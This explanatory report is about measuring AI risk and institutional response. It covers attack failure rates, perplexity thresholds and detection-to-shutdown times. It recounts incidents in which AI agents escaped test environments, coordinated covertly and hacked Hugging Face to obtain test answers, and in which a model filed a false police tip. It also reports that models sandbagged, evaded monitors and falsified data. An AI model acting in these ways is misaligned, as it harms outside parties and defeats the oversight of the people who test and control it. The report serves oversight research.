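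Failure rates near 1 in 500 are possible on some tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. The defence's success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell from about 1 in 27 to about 1 in 480. These tests used automated attackers and concerned a different danger, so they don't show that safeguards against a determined human expert are equally good.

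### Which assumptions do attackers break?

The calculation in the example assumes that:

- the estimates of 50 attackers and 1 in 1,000 extra success are right
- each attacker makes one attempt, and a blocked attempt is no help at all
- the trials are independent and resemble real attacks
- attackers can't get around the safeguards
- the model and its safeguards stay as they were during the test
- the testers recognise every failure

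The estimates of attackers and their success come from expert judgement, and an error in them changes the whole calculation. Attackers can deliberately undermine most of the other assumptions.

Attackers can try repeatedly and share what works. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts against a failure rate of 1 in 500 has an 18% chance of getting through. If all 50 attackers do this, the added risk is about 0.009 a year, or 90 times the tolerance, even though the safeguards have met their KCI threshold. If one attacker finds a jailbreak that works on almost any request and posts it online, all 50 may get through, and the risk returns to 0.05.

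A large number of trials may also contain few independent ones. If testers try 150 versions of each of ten known tricks, they will have 1,500 results but may learn little more than whether the safeguards can handle those ten tricks. A real attacker will look for a trick that wasn't tested. Others may split a dangerous task into requests that each look harmless, or steal the model's weights and run the model without filters.

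Testers can deal with some of this by changing what they count. In one set of OpenAI's tests, automated attackers adjust their approach over several turns in response to the model's answers. They get n attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. These attackers are also quite different from the ones used in training, so the model can't pass just by recognising familiar attacks.

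For the regulator in the example, a "trial" should therefore be a whole campaign, with as many attempts as a real attacker would make. Showing a failure rate of 1 in 500 would take 1,500 independent campaigns, which would be far more expensive than 1,500 requests. It might be impossible with human experts, since there may not be enough people with the necessary skills.

The rule of three is most useful for rejecting weak claims. A developer that has run 100 trials without a failure can justify claiming a failure rate below about 3%, but not one as low as 1 in 500. Even after a million trials, the developer may still know little about an attack that none of them included.

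### Perplexity as a shared measure

Most KRIs test for dangers that someone has already thought of. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed a more general measure, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He wants developers to publish their models' perplexity and use it, with other measurements, to set common limits on how capable the models may become.

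A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

Suppose a model gives the three tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, so the perplexity is exp(1.39), or 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect one would have 1.

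OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, measured on its own internal code. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to the following typical probabilities for the correct token:

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
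| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | About 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Models at these levels have very different abilities, even though the differences in perplexity look small. Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear at the next level and thinks developers may not be testing for them. The best argument for measuring perplexity is that a fall could indicate that a new ability may be coming, even one nobody has foreseen, while a test of hacking skill can't reveal unforeseen dangers.

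Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a first limit and promise not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example of such a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. The limit and the milestone have the form of a KRI/KCI pair, but the KCI is still missing. The proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to Reuters, as cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

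Perplexity scores are also hard to compare across laboratories. Developers test on different texts, and a model trained mostly on code will predict code better than an equally capable model trained mostly on novels. Models also divide text into tokens differently, which Taylor and McCoy identify in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* as a source of systematic differences in scores. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a sentence, and the negative logarithm of that probability is 6. Log-perplexity divides this total by the number of tokens, so it is 2 for a model that splits the sentence into three tokens and 1 for a model that splits it into six, even though both predicted the sentence equally well.

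Two companies' scores on the same text are directly comparable if their models use the same tokens, as Microsoft's and OpenAI's do. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reproduces an announcement by Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text. For companies that use different tokens, Suleyman suggests dividing by the length of the text in bytes, which does not depend on how a model splits it. Companies would also need a common test text that none of them had used in training.

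A more serious weakness is that perplexity doesn't capture gains from longer reasoning. Training a model to work through a problem in many steps before answering greatly increases what it can do but doesn't improve its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and is far more capable. If developers had agreed on a limit just below GPT-4's score, most of that progress could have happened without anyone crossing it.

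The lower limit of perplexity is also unknown, because some of any text is unpredictable. Pachocki expects improvements in perplexity to shrink as models approach that limit, while each small improvement brings a larger gain in ability. A regulator that spaced its perplexity thresholds evenly would then allow larger and larger jumps in ability between them.

Finally, perplexity isn't directly tied to any particular harm. A regulator can't put a log-perplexity of 0.70 into the worked example, because nobody knows how much a model at that level would help an attacker. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. Perplexity is therefore better suited to deciding when to test a model more thoroughly, which is how regulators already use computing power. One advantage over computing power is that perplexity also reflects improvements from more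 efficient training methods.

### Loss of control

Analysts can describe the steps of a cyberattack, even if they can't estimate the probabilities well, but they don't agree on what counts as loss of control. Stix and colleagues found no common definition in research on AI or in other safety-critical industries. Some writers think loss of control requires a superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". The *International AI Safety Report* restricts the term to cases with no clear path to regaining control, but the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not.

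These differences affect what an indicator would count. A bill in the US Senate defines loss of control to include any system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended. A coding agent that deleted files outside its assigned folder could meet that definition, but not the *International AI Safety Report*'s if its operators could simply switch it off. A regulator using the bill's definition might therefore record thousands of cases in a year when a regulator using the report's recorded none.

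No agreed threshold exists either. OpenAI has proposed three tiers, which combine what a model can do with how well it can hide what it is doing:

| Tier | Ability | Concealment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but not at an expert's level | Deceives people only in narrow situations, when heavily prompted |
| 2 | Broadly matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks | Can reliably evade detection by many kinds of test, including monitoring of its reasoning |
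| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts about AI self-improvement. Tier 3 would be especially hard to use as a threshold, because a model reaches it partly by making the measurements unreliable. A developer would have to act before a model reached that tier, while the developer's monitors still worked.

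Parts of tier 2 may be close. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected, and could sometimes evade monitors during sabotage tasks. Testers had pushed it to evade monitoring, so the results show its ability to do these things but not whether it is inclined to.

To measure inclination, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of the tests that simulated the original exercise. OpenAI reports that Astra never did. The rule of three applies here too, so 300 such tests without an attempt would still be compatible with a rate of 1%. That limit would hold only for situations like the ones tested, and only if the model behaved the same way when it didn't suspect a test.

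OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks and counted how often its monitors flagged serious misbehaviour. Astra received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. It may have misbehaved less or hidden its misbehaviour better. A developer can interpret such a count only if it separately checks how much misbehaviour its monitors miss.

The speed of AI research is easier to measure. One of OpenAI's signs of Critical self-improvement is that, for several months, each generation of progress takes about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. If it waited three months to confirm the pace, it would already have made about three generations of progress. Its leading indicator, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, could give an earlier warning but is harder to define.

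Stix and colleagues suggest a different approach. Since researchers don't yet understand which abilities and inclinations would lead to a loss of control, they recommend limiting the circumstances in which people use AI:

- Deployment context: what the system is for and where it operates. People should identify high-stakes uses, such as military work, critical infrastructure and AI research, and check whether a failure could spread to other systems.
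- Affordances: the resources and opportunities the system has for affecting the world. People should ask whether the task really needs each one, and what harm it could enable.
- Permissions: what the system may do with its affordances without asking. People should grant only the minimum that the task requires.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to order medicines. The deployment context is the hospital's supply chain. A connection to suppliers' ordering systems is an affordance, and the authority to spend up to $1,000 without a pharmacist's approval is a permission. An inspector could check all three without knowing how intelligent the system is. The hospital could also lower the spending limit immediately, whereas retraining the model would take much longer.

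This makes the approach more practical than any existing threshold for loss of control, but it doesn't establish how much access is too much for a given model. Stix and colleagues don't estimate the likelihood of particular scenarios or propose capability thresholds. They warn that advanced systems might manipulate users into granting more access.

A capable model might also gain access that nobody gave it. In the 2026 Hugging Face incident, AI agents taking a hacking test for OpenAI broke into another company's systems. Limits on affordances and permissions work only while the model can't break through the security that enforces them, so developers who rely on these limits still need to measure how well their models can hack.

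## How is an institution's own ability to respond measured?

A developer can test its models and safeguards thoroughly and still not know whether its staff would notice a failure and stop it in time. Much of that ability can be measured with a clock. Six indicators cover most of it:

- Coverage: the share of AI activity that people or software monitor.
- Time to detect: the delay between the start of a problem and an alert.
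- Time to decide: the delay between the alert and an order to stop.
- Time to stop: the delay between the order and the end of the activity.
- Time to report: the delay between discovering an incident and telling the people affected or a regulator.
- Authority to halt: who may give the order, and whether that person is on duty.

### OpenAI's one-hour target

OpenAI published figures for several of these in 2026. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set a goal of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of monitors detecting something worrying. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are "expected to pause" the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In November the company added Control Room, a central system for cutting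 off research jobs.

| Step | Longest time intended | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 30 minutes | The monitors pick up worrying activity |
| Decision | 30 minutes | The system pages staff |
| Stop | 35 seconds | Control Room receives the order |

The total is 60 minutes and 35 seconds. These are OpenAI's own targets and design limits, and nobody outside the company has audited them. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results for Control Room, how often staff have used it, or figures on false alarms.

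Control Room is sensibly designed. Each research job has an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. After a stop order, the model produces nothing more for the job, even if the researcher's own program keeps running. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that OpenAI did not want to rely on the research programs, which are scattered and change often. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses all requests.

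A more serious limitation is that the hour begins only when the monitors detect something. Before July 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and its largest training runs. By August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above used tools, and for all tool use by Astra. By November it was monitoring all internal use of frontier models with tools, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

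Monitoring costs money because it requires extra chips. With OpenAI's monitoring overhead of about 20%, a job that needs 1,000 chips would need roughly 200 more. A company short of chips would be tempted to monitor less.

Small gaps in coverage can matter more than the speed of the response. Suppose a company monitors 90% of its AI activity and stops any incident there within an hour, but takes 72 days to find incidents in the other 10%. If incidents are spread evenly across its activity, the median incident lasts no more than an hour, but the average is more than seven days. A regulator that asked only for the median response time would miss the long delays in the unmonitored 10%.

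False alarms matter too, because a company could meet any time limit by stopping everything. If monitors raised 100 alerts a day and each took half an hour to clear, clearing them would take 50 staff hours a day. Tired reviewers might then dismiss real warnings. Anthropic had a similar problem in spring 2026, when its automated checks on training tasks flagged faults faster than people could deal with them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false positives, which left flawed tasks in training for longer.

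An incident tested OpenAI's targets a month after the company published them. On 20 September, a research model found a gap in its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run did not stop automatically as expected, which led to confusion about whether anyone should stop it.

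Detection therefore took half the target time. Unauthorised internet access would presumably be the most severe kind of alert, and if so, the decision took several times longer than the 30 minutes allowed. Control Room fixes the mechanical part of that failure, but it doesn't help staff who are unsure whether to give the order. OpenAI now also stops a job automatically when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

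### The Hugging Face incident as a test of response

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, tested OpenAI's response under much worse conditions. During cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's agents escaped their restricted environment, communicated through an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the test answers. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's finding that about 700 agents took part in the attack over six days.

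The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
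| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident, then repairs the affected service and resumes evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion that it detected earlier that week |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and contacts Hugging Face |
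| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did, even though OpenAI's models were carrying it out. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

How long OpenAI took to detect the problem depends on where one starts counting. The alert of 19 July came 54 days after the agents' first unauthorised internet access and 22 days after the alert of 27 June. The discovery that OpenAI's agents were involved came 9 days after they entered Hugging Face's production systems. The longer figures are more useful for judging the institution, because some of its staff already had part of the evidence.

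According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They repaired the service and restarted the evaluations, and the agents were back on the internet about two days after the repaired service came online. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call on 27 June had traced the suspicious activity to agents using the message board, but still decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. So a faster alarm alone would not have been enough.

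OpenAI could act on a warning when the warning reached people who understood it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published the same week in July, describes how the company paused staff access to a long-running model that had failed in ways the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring.

Stopping all work with a family of models also took longer than stopping one evaluation. OpenAI began halting the evaluation soon after the alert of 19 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family. They then found another version, which they shut down on 29 July. An institution that measures its time to stop should therefore specify what it is stopping, since it can stop one job in 35 seconds and still take ten days to stop a whole family of models.

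Hugging Face's own response was quicker. Agents entered its systems over a weekend, and the company detected and announced the intrusion within the following week. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. Safeguards on the commercial models the company tried first blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used a model with public weights instead. Having suitable tools ready is part of the ability to respond, but response times don't reflect it until there is an emergency.

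### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has since widened its monitoring and restricted what research jobs can access. It is also writing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, who may pause an activity and who may approve restarting it. The restart rule matters because OpenAI had resumed the evaluations in July before anyone understood what had happened.

The new 30-minute rule might have changed the outcome on 27 June. At the time, staff could let the evaluation continue because they thought the activity was harmless. Under the new rule, they are expected to pause an evaluation after a top-priority alert unless the alert is false. The 27 June alert was real, but the rule would have applied only if the system had given it top priority. OpenAI is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answered a page, and eventually wants fully automatic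 shutdown for severe cases.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but the company improved the monitors using what it learned from that incident, so they should be good at recognising it and may do less well against a different kind. A page is also useful only if the person who receives it acts on it.

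Even an hour could be too slow for some harms. On 11 July, the agents took 26 minutes to go from first extracting data from Hugging Face's production systems to sharing its credentials with one another. They spread much more slowly, taking just under 13 hours to get from one compromised machine to high-level access across several clusters, according to Jeff Brown, a security specialist quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). A response within an hour could have prevented most of that spread, but not the first theft.

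Jake Williams, another specialist quoted by the security advisory firm IANS, was harsher. He called OpenAI's failure to add monitoring after it knew what the agents were exploiting "nothing short of negligence". IANS recommends that companies define in advance when an agent's behaviour becomes an incident, and what staff must do then. On-call staff would then apply a set threshold instead of deciding case by case.

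Outsiders have had limited opportunity to check OpenAI's account of its response. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings of May and June and the shutdown after 19 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for companies to log such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations.

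### The false police tip

Anthropic's slowest step in 2026 was also detection. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing records of its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July. It stopped all such evaluations the same day it found that models might have accessed real systems, but the earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had usually checked evaluations afterwards, by running automated reviews on a sample of the records. A later search, which covered 481 million records according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, brought the number of incidents to four.

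A smaller case has clearer dates. On 18 July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

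Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic therefore took 72 days to detect the incident and another 9 to report it. The police had not known about the tip until then, and called the "two-month delay" unacceptable. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. The tip did no known damage to the case, but only because the police's spam filter caught it.

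OpenAI's one-hour figure is a target for the most severe alerts in monitored activity, while Anthropic's two-month figure is its actual response time for a minor incident that no monitor caught, so comparing them doesn't fairly show which company responds faster. OpenAI's actual response time in July was also a matter of weeks. It is fairer to compare each company's intentions with its own results.

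Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October with several other cases. One model had submitted a real government form while practising on what should have been a copy. Others had used access tokens to reach public data that normally costs money, and one had exploited a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies, and that Anthropic briefed the White House and told each agency.

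Anthropic ended the testing process that had produced the tip and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show its safeguards are reliable. It also built tools to detect and block such actions. In tests, these tools blocked every reported case, according to ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. As with OpenAI's improved monitors, success on known cases was the minimum to expect.

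Anthropic had already introduced a monitor for attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and then alerts a person. When the monitor works, no time is spent deciding whether to intervene. Automatic stops make sense for evaluations because wrongly blocking one does a company little harm. They would be harder to justify for a system that a hospital depends on.

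### Grading companies' safety frameworks

Few companies publish response times, so outsiders mostly grade the documents in which companies describe how they manage severe risks. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded 12 companies for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company, they gave a percentage score on every criterion, with the passages that supported it and their reasons.

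The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best existing commitment on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
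| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The large gap in governance means that companies could improve a great deal by copying one another, without waiting for new science.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Most scored near zero on looking for unknown risks, and their plans for preventing loss of control were mostly research directions. The weaknesses in governance are the most relevant to a company's ability to respond. Many companies used phrases like "may consider" when describing serious steps such as pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

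The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers company practice more broadly. For its November 2025 comparison of frameworks, the institute looked at eight companies and found no public safety framework for three: DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Among the rest, xAI had the most numerical limits. It required its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. But xAI did not connect either limit to a particular route to harm or to the safeguards it would require.

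Both comparisons predate the incidents of 2026. A more basic limitation of both, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, is that a company may do more or less than it has written down. Stelling and colleagues graded whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and another assessor might have scored some of them differently. Their criteria come from the risk management method of Campos and colleagues, so a company with a different but sound approach might score badly. Some of the people who developed that method also helped with the grading.

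Anthropic had the highest score but took 72 days to notice the police tip. The delay doesn't discredit the grading, which didn't test speed. Documents can show that a company has promised nothing, that nobody has a clear right to stop a model, or that a new version of a promise is weaker than the last, but not whether the person on call will stop a model when necessary. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves decisions to the company's leadership, overseen by a committee of the board. That arrangement suits a decision about releasing a model, which can take weeks, but an incident requires someone who can act alone.

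Vague wording also makes a framework harder to enforce. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a violation is hard to prove if the company promised only to "consider" a pause.

### Kill switches and reporting deadlines

Lawmakers have tried to set requirements for response directly. Two members of the US House of Representatives, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face incident. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to maintain ways to suspend their systems or shut them down, which could include cutting off users, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

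A legal duty of this kind would mainly address how long it takes to stop. It might have helped in September, when OpenAI's run failed to stop automatically. It would have done much less in May and June, when OpenAI could have ended the evaluation but saw no reason to. A stronger requirement would cover the whole sequence by requiring a minimum level of monitoring, a named person with authority to halt, and regular drills. Even then, it could not cover models with published weights.

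Other laws limit how long developers can take to report an incident. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027. These periods generally start when the developer learns of the incident, so they do not limit how long detection can take.

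Deadlines that run from discovery leave out the time before it, as the 2026 cases show. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it made the connection, and the public a day later. That was well within 72 hours of discovery, even though OpenAI had missed warnings for weeks. Anthropic told the police 9 days after finding the false tip, which would meet a 15-day limit but not a 72-hour one, though the tip was probably too minor to count under either law. A company that monitors less will discover fewer incidents and so have fewer deadlines to meet. Regulators could reduce this advantage by requiring each report to include the date the incident began and the date of the first warning, whether or not anyone understood it at the time.

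### Who measures the regulators?

A regulator that demands quick responses from companies should be able to respond quickly itself. Four kinds of indicator would be a reasonable start:

| Indicator | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Staff | How many people can check a developer's risk estimate, and how many such posts are vacant |
| Access | The share of frontier models that the regulator can examine before release and during internal deployment |
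| Speed | Days from learning of an incident, or receiving a model, to a decision |
| Power to block | Whether the regulator can order a halt, and who can sign the order outside office hours |

The 2026 incidents suggest that public authorities would score poorly on access. The Philadelphia police learned from Anthropic about the false tip. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about five weeks after the company announced the Hugging Face incident, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios. An investigation that slow can establish blame and discourage future failures, but it can't contain an incident in progress.

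Regulators also lack some powers. According to WLRN, the proposed Frontier Act would let the US commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", and would create an official who could license independent assessors. The bill would therefore add to a regulator's access and its power to block, but the regulator would still need enough qualified people to recognise an imminent risk.

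Nobody appears to publish all four measures for any AI regulator. The scorecards from SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute cover companies. Legislatures examine agencies' budgets and performance, but you cannot tell from a budget whether an agency could assess a new model in three weeks or nine months. Developers have little reason to want a more capable regulator, and an agency may not want to publicize its weaknesses, so a national audit office or a parliamentary committee would probably have to take the measurements.

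Speed would be a dangerous indicator by itself, because an agency could get faster by approving everything. An auditor should also check whether the evidence supported a sample of the agency's decisions, including decisions to clear models.

Drills could measure much of the rest. An auditor could send a mock report of an escaped model at midnight on a Saturday and time how long it takes to reach someone with the power to order a halt. Companies could run the same exercise with false alerts. If an institution met the deadline in all of 30 independent drills, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 10% of deadlines. This assumes that real emergencies resemble the drills and that staff don't know which alerts are fake.

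## Can the measurements be trusted?

A low score on a test of dangerous behaviour may mean that an AI model is safe, but it may also mean that the testers didn't try hard enough or that the model detected the test and changed its behaviour. Emergency drills are similarly unreliable if an institution's staff can tell a fake alert from a real one.

### Abilities that tests miss

Under-elicitation is a failure to draw out an ability that a model has. It can happen when testers give the model poor tools, too little computing time or too few attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of attempts. Testers who make six attempts have only a 47% chance of seeing it succeed at least once (1 − 0.9⁶), but an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 99.5% chance.

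*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR's staff try to avoid the problem. They run a model on a few practice tasks to find the software that suits it best and to fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run it six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all, and check that it had enough tokens to finish. They also look for runs in which it cheated, because cheating would make it seem more capable than it is. This usually takes at least one or two weeks, whereas Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra.

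A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI reviewer read GPT-5's reasoning and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not sandbagging. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" gave METR more confidence that its results were not misleading. Astra can sandbag undetected when told to, and OpenAI found that even monitors built to catch it failed. METR's method is therefore less reliable than it was for GPT-5.

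Developers can also check their tests against experience. If users get a model to do something that testers could not, the developer should assume that its tests of the next model will have similar gaps.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. Researchers usually estimate it by counting how often the model mentions a test in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Apollo tested Astra for deception and sabotage in six simulated settings. According to OpenAI's summary, Astra voiced awareness of a test in 41.1% of samples at very high reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same level. Astra's rate was 50.6% at maximum effort.

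In one setting, a research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo still didn't consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because Apollo had little time and Astra was often aware that it was being tested.

A simple model shows how much awareness of being tested could distort such a result. Suppose an AI misbehaves at a rate p, except when it recognises a test, and it recognises a share q of tests. Testers will then measure a rate of (1 − q)p. If q is 50%, they will measure half the true rate, a fairly small error by the standards of AI risk estimates, but if q is 99%, they will measure only a hundredth of it. Awareness alone could explain the fall from 36% to 0.17% only if Astra recognised about 99.5% of the tests, roughly twice the share it mentioned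 recognising even at maximum effort. So part of the improvement may well be real. But an AI can recognise a test without writing this down, and nobody knows how often Astra did so.

For the same reason, a drop in how often a model mentions tests isn't necessarily good news. Forkast reports that Apollo found voiced awareness of being tested in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have noticed fewer tests, or just mentioned fewer of them. The two figures for GPT-5.5, 43% here and 27.7% in the comparison with Astra, suggest that the rate depends heavily on the tests and settings.

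The problem predates Astra. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), special training cut the rate at which o3 withheld or distorted relevant information from 13% to 0.4%, but OpenAI warned that better recognition of tests might have contributed to the fall. Apollo later had a similar problem testing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It found no egregious misalignment but thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments, according to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*.

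Awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated world where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often considered that the world might be simulated, and sometimes spotted real mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it correctly believed the targets were fake, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. AISI couldn't yet tell whether this was the case, and noted that in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly called parts of their environment simulated before they acted.

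The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI's simulation of its staff's coding tasks started from real past conversations, and Astra voiced awareness of being tested in only 9.6% of the simulated tasks. When another model had to pick the real version of a task from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra's rate of serious misbehaviour was still about 57% lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is better evidence than Apollo could get in three days, but it covers only ordinary office work.

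Testers can also directly measure whether a model can tell a test from real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and separately examined whether they could recognise such tests. A developer could agree in advance to treat a test as inconclusive if the model recognises it too often. OpenAI already suggests treating results from recognised tests like those from a test whose answers the model saw in training.

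### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

When tests are doubtful, developers rely more on monitoring models in use. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI measures it by giving a model tasks for which the correct verdict is known and asking a second model, the monitor, to judge what happened. For example, researchers may add a hint to a question and ask the monitor whether the hint changed the answer, or set an impossible coding task and ask whether the model cheated.

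The score, which OpenAI calls g-mean², is the share of true cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches all the cheating but scores zero because it clears no honest work.

OpenAI varies what the monitor can see:

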